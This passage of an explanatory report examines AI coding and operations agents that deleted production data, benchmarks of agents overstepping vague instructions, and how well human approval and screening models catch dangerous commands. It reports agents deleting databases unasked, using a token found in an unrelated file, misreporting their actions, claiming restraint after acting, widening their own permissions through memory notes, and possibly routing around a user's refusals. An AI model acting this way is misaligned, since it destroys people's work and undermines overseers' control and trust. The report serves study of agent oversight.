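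Permissions don't explain why an agent used its access as it did. PocketOS's agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. It could have stopped and reported the mismatch, as a person with the same token and task might well have done. The deletion was therefore overreach by the agent as well as a failure to limit its access.

An unrequested deletion may have no single cause, because it requires both an agent that attempts it and a credential that allows it. Suppose an agent attempts such a deletion in one task out of 1,000, and has a suitable credential in a tenth of those cases. One task in 10,000 then ends in an unrequested deletion. Making the agent ten times more careful would reduce this to one in 100,000, and so would making suitable credentials ten times rarer. The change to credentials is easier to check, because a company can inspect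 permissions directly but needs many trials to learn how often an agent attempts something it shouldn't.

A permission error can also be evidence of overconfidence if the owner chose the permission. Grigorev knew that his agent could change live infrastructure, and he let it run without approval prompts. Crane didn't know what his token could do, so its broad access doesn't show how much he trusted Cursor. At Amazon, a wrong access setting could reflect misplaced faith in Kiro, or it could be that nobody had examined the setting.

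### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing". Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar account, calling its own deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and saying it had panicked.

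When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, which includes its earlier commands and their results. It can therefore describe what it did correctly, but its account of why may be unreliable. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. An angry owner who demands an explanation is therefore likely to get an apology.

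Some of the statements can be checked. The deletion command in Crane's post matches the one in Railway's account. But Replit's agent was wrong about the backups in the same exchange in which it confessed. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", although SaaStr describes nine days of building.

One of the rules that the PocketOS agent confessed to breaking forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a version-control program, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so it violated the purpose of the rule but not its wording. The agent said that deleting a database is worse than the actions the rule lists, and counted it as a violation anyway. It is at least as possible that no rule the agent quoted covered the deletion as that the agent ignored a clear prohibition, which is what the confession suggests at face value. A gap in the rules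 would call for a different fix.

Railway's explanation of the agent's motives isn't independent evidence either. Railway could tell from its records which request arrived and with which token, but not why the agent sent it. SaaStr's claim that Replit's agent tried to "conceal" the deletion has the same weakness. The agent gave false information, but its statement about rollback could have come from ignorance. SaaStr itself notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal recovery documentation.

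A complete log of the agent's tool calls and their results would be better evidence. Anything the agent wrote before it acted is also more useful than what it wrote afterwards. The "cleaner and simpler" argument may not have been the real reason for Claude's proposal, but Grigorev read and accepted it, so it helps to explain his decision.

### Disasters without a denominator

These cases show that capable agents can destroy production data, but not how often they do. To estimate a rate, someone would also have to count the sessions in which agents had similar access and nothing went wrong. If the three deletions were the only ones in 30,000 sessions with production access, the rate would be one in 10,000, and a company running 5,000 such sessions a year could expect a loss every two years. If there were 30 million sessions, the same company could expect one every 2,000 years.

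The number of losses is just as uncertain. In *Poll*, Sutter mentions regularly hearing of agents that deleted production data or did things they had been told not to do, but the total number of such reports is unknown. Many companies have good reasons to keep quiet. Other incidents are widely publicized. ABC News reported that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and anyone who counted articles instead of events would count the PocketOS deletion many times.

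Publicity also affects which cases people learn from. All three organisations were small, and in each account the founder was heavily involved in both setup and recovery. A large operations team may separate its systems better, but it also has more credentials left where an agent could find them. None of the cases involves a model as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6.

People also delete databases without an AI agent being involved. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts other companies' code, was trying to repair a lagging copy of the company's database and deleted the live data by mistake. GitLab lost about six hours of data and found that several of its backup methods were not working. The three later cases closely resemble this one, in which someone mistook a production system for something disposable and then found that the backups weren't what they had assumed.

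An agent's involvement in a disaster doesn't show that a person would have done better. Grigorev thinks he would have avoided this mistake by hand, because he wouldn't have unpacked the production list and then run a command to destroy everything on it. That is believable, but he made that judgment knowing the outcome. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and the same access, and count the uneventful attempts as well as the disasters.

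## What do agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

People who give an agent a short instruction usually assume that it will work out what they meant or ask if it can't, as a colleague probably would. Grigorev, for instance, remembered expecting to see a list before the agent deleted anything. Nobody seems to have measured how common this assumption is among operations staff, but an instruction like "clean up the old branches" makes little sense without it.

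Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do the same. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July and covers 69 kinds of task, such as restarting a service, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They cite the PocketOS deletion as an example of the problem.

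### From a named branch to "the old one"

Each task has 32 versions, which differ only in the wording of the instruction. The system, the tools and the correct action stay the same. The wording varies along three axes:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague wish.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The instruction places the action either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

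That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, and 2,208 prompts in all.

One of the tasks is deleting stale branches, which are abandoned lines of work in a code project. Suppose the user wants to delete "alex/login-test", and the project also contains "alex/login-fix" and a colleague's unfinished "sam/login". (These names and the wording below are made up.) The target could become less certain in four steps:

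1. "Delete the branch alex/login-test."
2. "Delete Alex's login branch."
3. "Delete the stale login branch."
4. "Delete the old one."

The correct action is the same in every version, but by the fourth the agent cannot be sure what it is. After the run, a program compares the files, command logs and services with their state beforehand. It checks the changes against a list of objects the agent should have changed and a list of everything it should have left alone.

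| What the agent does | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Deletes only alex/login-test | Safe success |
| Deletes alex/login-fix instead | Wrong target |
| Deletes alex/login-test with a needlessly destructive command | Excessive scope |
| Deletes every branch with "login" in its name | Wrong target and excessive scope |
| Asks which branch to delete | Clarification |
| Lists the candidates and stops | Deferral |

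A lucky guess counts as a safe success. On the other hand, each task has only one correct action, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible alternative.

### How many runs crossed a boundary?

According to the paper's abstract, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, by acting on a wrong target, exceeding the necessary scope or both. Those percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

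| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if it acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
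| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

(The paper also gives a share of runs in which nothing happened, but it doesn't fit the other columns. For OpenCode with Haiku it is 69.2%, although the agent acted in 47.7% of runs.)

An engineer about to send a vague instruction needs the share of all runs, but one who can see that the agent has already changed something needs the higher figure, which covers only the runs where the agent made a change.

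DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it crossed the most boundaries but also had the most safe successes, and a team that counted only successes would pick it.

Asking more questions didn't necessarily prevent mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it crossed a boundary in about the same share of all runs in both. It had fewer safe successes and fewer deferrals in Codex, so many of the extra questions may have come in runs where it would have done no harm anyway.

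### Unclear targets and high stakes

The table shows results at the two ends of each axis, pooled across the five configurations. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted, and a run can count toward both wrong target and excessive scope.

| Instruction | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
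| Vaguest target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Small blast radius | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Large blast radius | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The agents became slightly more cautious when the target was vague, but not nearly enough. They acted in 11 percentage points fewer runs with the vaguest targets than with the clearest, while the share of their actions that were safe fell from 68% to 9%. This means they crossed a boundary in about 23% of all runs with the clearest targets and 54% with the vaguest. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it.

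Signs of high stakes made almost no difference to whether agents asked, although a mistake that would do more harm justifies asking at a lower chance of error. The test was fairly weak because it compared only two levels of stakes and changed only the wording, but the result was similar in all five configurations.

A different test supports the same conclusion. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other required the model to refuse or ask a question. Models correctly refused or asked 58.5% of the time when the task would change something and 61.8% when it only involved getting information.

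Agents seem to notice stakes when asked to judge an action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether they would go ahead. Making the action irreversible, such as deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash, lowered the share who would act by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, though some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. But when the models had to carry out the same kinds of task with tools, all of them were less likely to ask first. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments and 4.2% of its tool runs.

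The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways. For example, the tool version never mentioned permission. Still, an engineer who tests an agent by asking "Would you check with me before deleting this?" may get a falsely reassuring answer.

Ji and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that agents ask about targets more than about danger because a missing target gives them a concrete question to ask, such as "Which of these three branches?" A dangerous action may involve no missing fact, so the agent would have to ask for permission instead, which Pochampally treats as a separate reason to ask.

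Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often on the tasks closest to incident response. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and observability, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven groups of tasks. A routing rule or an alert setting can also affect services that nobody mentioned, whereas deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch. The 77.2% is less certain because the infrastructure group is small, and the paper lists seven kinds of task in that group but elsewhere counts three.

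### Why these rates don't forecast ordinary use

Ji and colleagues switched off approval prompts, so nobody could stop a bad command. They also made most of the 2,208 instructions vague on purpose. Only 69 (3%) were fully explicit, and they produced the rest by swapping phrases in a template. Engineers presumably name their targets more often than that, and an agent in a real company could look for clues in old tickets or chat messages.

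The agents used real versions of light tools such as git, but imitations of heavier ones such as the Kubernetes command-line tool. The imitations reproduce the real commands and error messages, so using them probably matters less than the choice of prompts. The choice of models matters more, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small and no longer recent, and the strongest current models might do considerably better.

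### Do newer models ask?

Newer models still go beyond their instructions, though less often on tasks that aren't designed to be vague. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses took an action the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

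In this test, the agent could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused unauthorised proposals. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't randomly assign which agents asked, so the limits may have been easier to notice in the runs where agents did.

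Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a restriction that nobody mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, varying what information was missing. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of tasks and respected the restrictions in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but respected the restrictions in 4.7% of runs, and no run did both.

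The agents could not have known about these restrictions, and the same was true of some of the hidden limits in Fu and colleagues' test. But the user sees a finished task either way, so a high completion rate can hide the problem completely.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For every run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average for the same task with complete instructions. Success rose by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when the restrictions were missing. Asking would have let agents finish much of the work they left undone, but it would have prevented few of the cases in which they broke restrictions.

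There is some evidence that agents ask questions in everyday use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This doesn't show whether it asks when it matters. In Liu and colleagues' test, some agents acted and then claimed to have held back. That happened in only 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, but an engineer who believed the claim would have no reason to look for damage.

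### Getting agents to ask, or not to need to

The simplest remedy is to write down what the agent may do. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. Most of these cases were short and artificial, though, and Lemkin's agent deleted his database despite a clear written freeze.

The benefit of stating what the user has agreed to also depends on the task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code clean-up jobs and similar work with and without a paragraph stating this. In one job, a folder of junk files also held the only copy of some production passwords. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing the paragraph raised by 12 to 17 percentage points the share of runs in which the agent went too far. In a larger set where other features also varied, the effect for one model shrank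 from 17.1 points to 2.6.

The harness made a bigger difference. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents went too far in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands finished at least as many tasks overall. Asking first may not explain the whole gap, because the two harnesses differ in other ways and the OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out.

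Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when unsure either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their method trains a model to decide when to ask and to ask questions that recover the missing information.

Other training results are also encouraging. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model matched GPT-5 on incomplete programming requests while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), training one model to ask better questions also helped it finish more tasks, including in areas it wasn't trained on. None of these results comes from live operations, where the person who could answer may be asleep.

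An offhand remark can also lead an agent to stop asking for confirmation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions, and 93% of these notes gave it broader permission than the user had given.

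The researchers later gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, including a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. Notes with broader wording didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions, so a reader couldn't reliably identify the dangerous notes.

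## Does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Agents don't reliably ask before they do something risky, so many harnesses use approval prompts. These prompts protect the system only if people refuse harmful commands, and one large test suggests they usually don't. In that test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The testers were doing coding exercises, though, and there seems to be no similar test with on-call engineers.

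### Four ways to oversee an agent

Besides approving each action, a person can watch the agent and interrupt it, or let it finish and review the result. A company can also have a second model screen each action and block those that look dangerous. Many people combine these methods. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69.2% of software practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

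The methods differ mainly in when someone can stop a mistake. An approval prompt would have delayed PocketOS's nine-second deletion until someone responded. Anyone watching would have had to step in earlier, when the agent started looking for a token in an unrelated file. A review afterwards would have taken place when the volume was already gone. A screening model might have blocked the request without interrupting anyone, if it had classified the request as dangerous.

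### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This seems to be evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, but it can't show whether anyone was careless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals may include all five harmful requests or none of them. A reviewer who refused exactly the five harmful requests would approve 99.5%, which looks more careless than 93%. We can't tell how well people review requests without knowing which ones were harmful.

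The rate also leaves out every command that ran without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

In August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may come from a change in the users or in how it counted approvals. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so people evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read commands less carefully.

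### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's experiment avoids the problem with approval rates because the researchers knew which request was harmful. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its screening model.

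The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the model blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlap:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. If real users caught harmful requests at the testers' rate, they would have a 48% chance of missing all five in the example above.

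Approval fatigue explains only part of why people miss dangerous commands. Testers caught only about 17% of them even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reducing the number of prompts, for example by confining the agent to a sandbox, might therefore improve people's attention without making them good reviewers. The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

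Real users could well do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An on-call engineer knows the system and has to deal with the consequences. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome these results, since it was announcing that screening would replace prompts as the default on several of its plans.

Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm on a scale where deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with model screening. But users chose their own settings and may have used each setting for different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless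 sessions the safety systems flagged under each setting.

### What developers say about their own care

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were, although many admit to lapses. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behaved, and 62.6% had doubted agents' reports of their own actions. At least 41 people must have given both answers, which are compatible because someone who understands agents well has good reason to doubt those reports. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

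Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. The answers also seem to depend on the question's wording, since 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

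In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible, and if they do, their hasty approvals may mostly be for harmless commands.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, give some reason to doubt that human approval catches an agent's mistakes. They surveyed 203 developers, 38% of whom worked on projects involving production systems. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer who carefully reviews an agent's script may therefore still approve the command that runs it without close review.

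The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approved just one of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar action quickly can also be reasonable.

Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show whether developers heard about the problems before or after they started approving actions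 without close review.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were more careful about four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production configurations. A diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check.

Even a careful refusal may not prevent what the engineer objects to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. If an engineer refuses to let an agent restart a database, for example, the refusal doesn't show whether the engineer objects to that command or to any interruption of the service.

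### Commands don't show their effects

A person can read an approval prompt closely and still not know what they are approving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, some of which described a security flaw but no actual harm. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Some reports involved both.

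One approval prompt was for "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Similarly, Grigorev knew what "terraform destroy" did but was wrong about which resources were on Terraform's list.

The engineer in Microsoft's scenario, who approves a restart at 3:47 a.m., is in much the same position. The engineer would have to question the diagnosis to see that the memory problem may come back, and that takes more time and knowledge than judging whether a restart is dangerous. An approval prompt is therefore a better check on overreach than on a bad repair.

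The 105 reports don't show how often approval fails. People file reports when something goes wrong or when they discover a flaw, so the sample leaves out cases where an approval prompt prevented damage. In some of the reports, approval was automatic, so nobody had a chance to refuse.

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that shows users the effects of an agent's work instead of its commands. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted users less. The approach suits coding better than operations, because YoloFS can hold back a change to a local file but not a request to a hosting company to delete a volume.

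### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Companies could try to avoid hasty approvals by setting rules in advance, while people have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether this works. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands.

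The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways. Some approved or refused each of the 18 actions. Others reviewed only the ten that a model had picked, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

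| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

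The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it looks cautious. It was reasonable for deletion, where "never" could also have blocked something useful. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary actions, but participants could not have known that.

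It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more overreach when asked. Part of the reason may be that those who disliked an action had already banned it, leaving only more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the whole difference. Of the 31 people whose rules sent the lounge pass back to them, 19 approved it. Even if the other four people with rules had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people asked to approve each action individually. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan didn't test this.

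Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, though nobody had asked it to. Approvals that went against people's own stated wishes are better evidence of mistakes. Before the simulated day, participants said whether the assistant should act, ask or never act in various situations. Under standing rules, they later received 56 prompts about overreach they had said should never happen, and they approved 24 of them.

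Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. If engineers are similar, a company can't judge its approval process by asking them whether they feel in control.

The experiment has other limits besides its participants' lack of software experience. Nothing real was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was 25 points, so the later recruits don't seem to have created it. However, only 16 of those 94 had standing rules.

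People who had to approve every action in this experiment blocked 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The plain-language descriptions may have helped, since "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easier to judge than a line of code. But the people and tasks were also different, so a fair test would show the same engineers the same actions in both plain-language and code prompts.

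### Watching the agent, or checking afterwards

Experienced users seem to rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. New Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%, according to Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

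Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each command can correct the agent by refusing, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The data don't show whether the interruptions stopped anything harmful.

Most interruptions are probably meant to correct an agent's direction or approach rather than to stop a dangerous command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well when an agent spends 20 minutes investigating the wrong service, but a deletion can finish before anyone reads the command.

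People need a record of what an agent did to review it afterwards, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. The finished code can't replace that record, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code.

Damage discovered late can also be hard to undo. Among the cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 40% involved files that the user couldn't fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but that figure is probably too high, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. The agent is unlikely to alert them. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

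### When a model does the checking

Anthropic's screening model first makes a quick decision about each potentially risky action, leaning towards blocking it. If its initial decision is to block the action, it reconsiders, reasoning step by step. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, just as a good explanation can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

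The second stage makes the system interrupt people less often but also makes it less safe. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The screening model can therefore make the same mistake as the agent when an instruction is vague.

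Some of the actions it has blocked would have been serious. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods and to delete hardware reservations that training jobs were using. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic selected these examples to illustrate its product, but they are close to ordinary operations work.

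Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, even though it found that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice could still be sound, because an engineer who checks two important changes a day may be far more attentive than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. Nobody seems to have measured this.

People may approve an agent's overreach even when a screening model sends it to them for review. In Yan's experiment, the model sent every case of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

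### Who takes over when the agent is stuck?

As agents handle more incidents, engineers get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then spend little time doing the work, but they have to take over when the automation fails, often in the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues, drawing on Bainbridge, add that as a system's failures become rarer, people become less practised at catching those that remain.

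The agent in the earlier example resolves 93 of 95 easy incidents and one of five severe outages in a year. Engineers used to work on all 100, but now they work only on the six the agent doesn't resolve, four of which are severe. On average, they get one incident every two months, usually a severe one, on a system they have barely worked on since the last.

Reliability engineers are debating how much incident response to hand over to agents. In March, Reed (2026) discussed the ironies of automation at a reliability engineering conference, in *The Ironies of AI²*. In August, Boris Tane argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that agents should answer alerts first. Tane contends that companies have designed their alerts, dashboards and rotas around scarce human attention, and that they ignore weak signals, such as a small rise in response times, to avoid waking engineers. In Tane's view,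 an agent could investigate all of these signals, fix what it can and page a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

Tane's proposal would let engineers sleep more, and agents might catch some problems before customers noticed them. It would also keep engineers involved, because the agent would often propose its fix as a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. But the plan would then depend on human approval, which has the weaknesses described above.

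Whether a human catches the mistake also depends on whether the agent detects that it is stuck. Agents in Fu and colleagues' test marked most of their partial repairs as complete, and an agent that has judged a problem fixed would not normally page anyone about it.

In Hochstein's reply, humans arrive late to an incident that the agent has made worse. This resembles Bainbridge's argument about operators who take over from failed automation, but Hochstein's engineers may also have to struggle against an agent that is still making changes. A controller that can handle many kinds of failure has to be complex, and complexity makes it harder for people to predict. Hochstein expects better models to be even harder to predict, because their behaviour may become more complicated without becoming more human.

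Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, and Tane accepts that people must handle some. They disagree on whether agents will hand over the difficult ones in time. Neither offers data on this, and the benchmarks don't measure how well engineers take over from an agent halfway through a failed repair.

Some companies have started with systems where mistakes do less harm. According to *Claude on call*, Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder for failures in its build and test systems. Failures in test systems are less likely to affect customers directly. At 10 one night, an engineer learned from a colleague that about 44 tests weren't running on a new service. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Finding the cause might once have been the start of an hour of work. Because a colleague had noticed the problem and told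 the engineer, this example doesn't show an agent deciding whether to wake someone.

Tane suggests that teams begin with a two-week trial. The agent gets read-only access and investigates the team's noisiest alert, posting its conclusion before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often its engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had missed.

The trial is easy to run and safe, but it would probably make the agent look better than it is, because the noisiest alert is likely to be routine and the agent doesn't repair anything. Engineers who read the agent's conclusion first may also just agree with it. The team could prevent this by having an engineer write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's, which would also give the engineer some practice.

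## Can observability and track records correct people's expectations?

Before a team gives an agent more access, it needs to know how often the agent succeeds. The agent's closing messages are a poor guide to that. Most operations teams already measure what their systems do, and a harness can log what the agent does, so better records are available. These records can reveal a mistaken expectation, but there is less evidence on whether people read them and change their minds.

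### Four records of one failed repair

Imagine that an agent responds to the payment incident and tries to roll back the faulty release. The rollback fails because the agent's credentials don't allow it, so the agent restarts the pod instead. It checks the response time once, finds it normal and closes the incident. Fifty minutes later the cache has filled the memory again.

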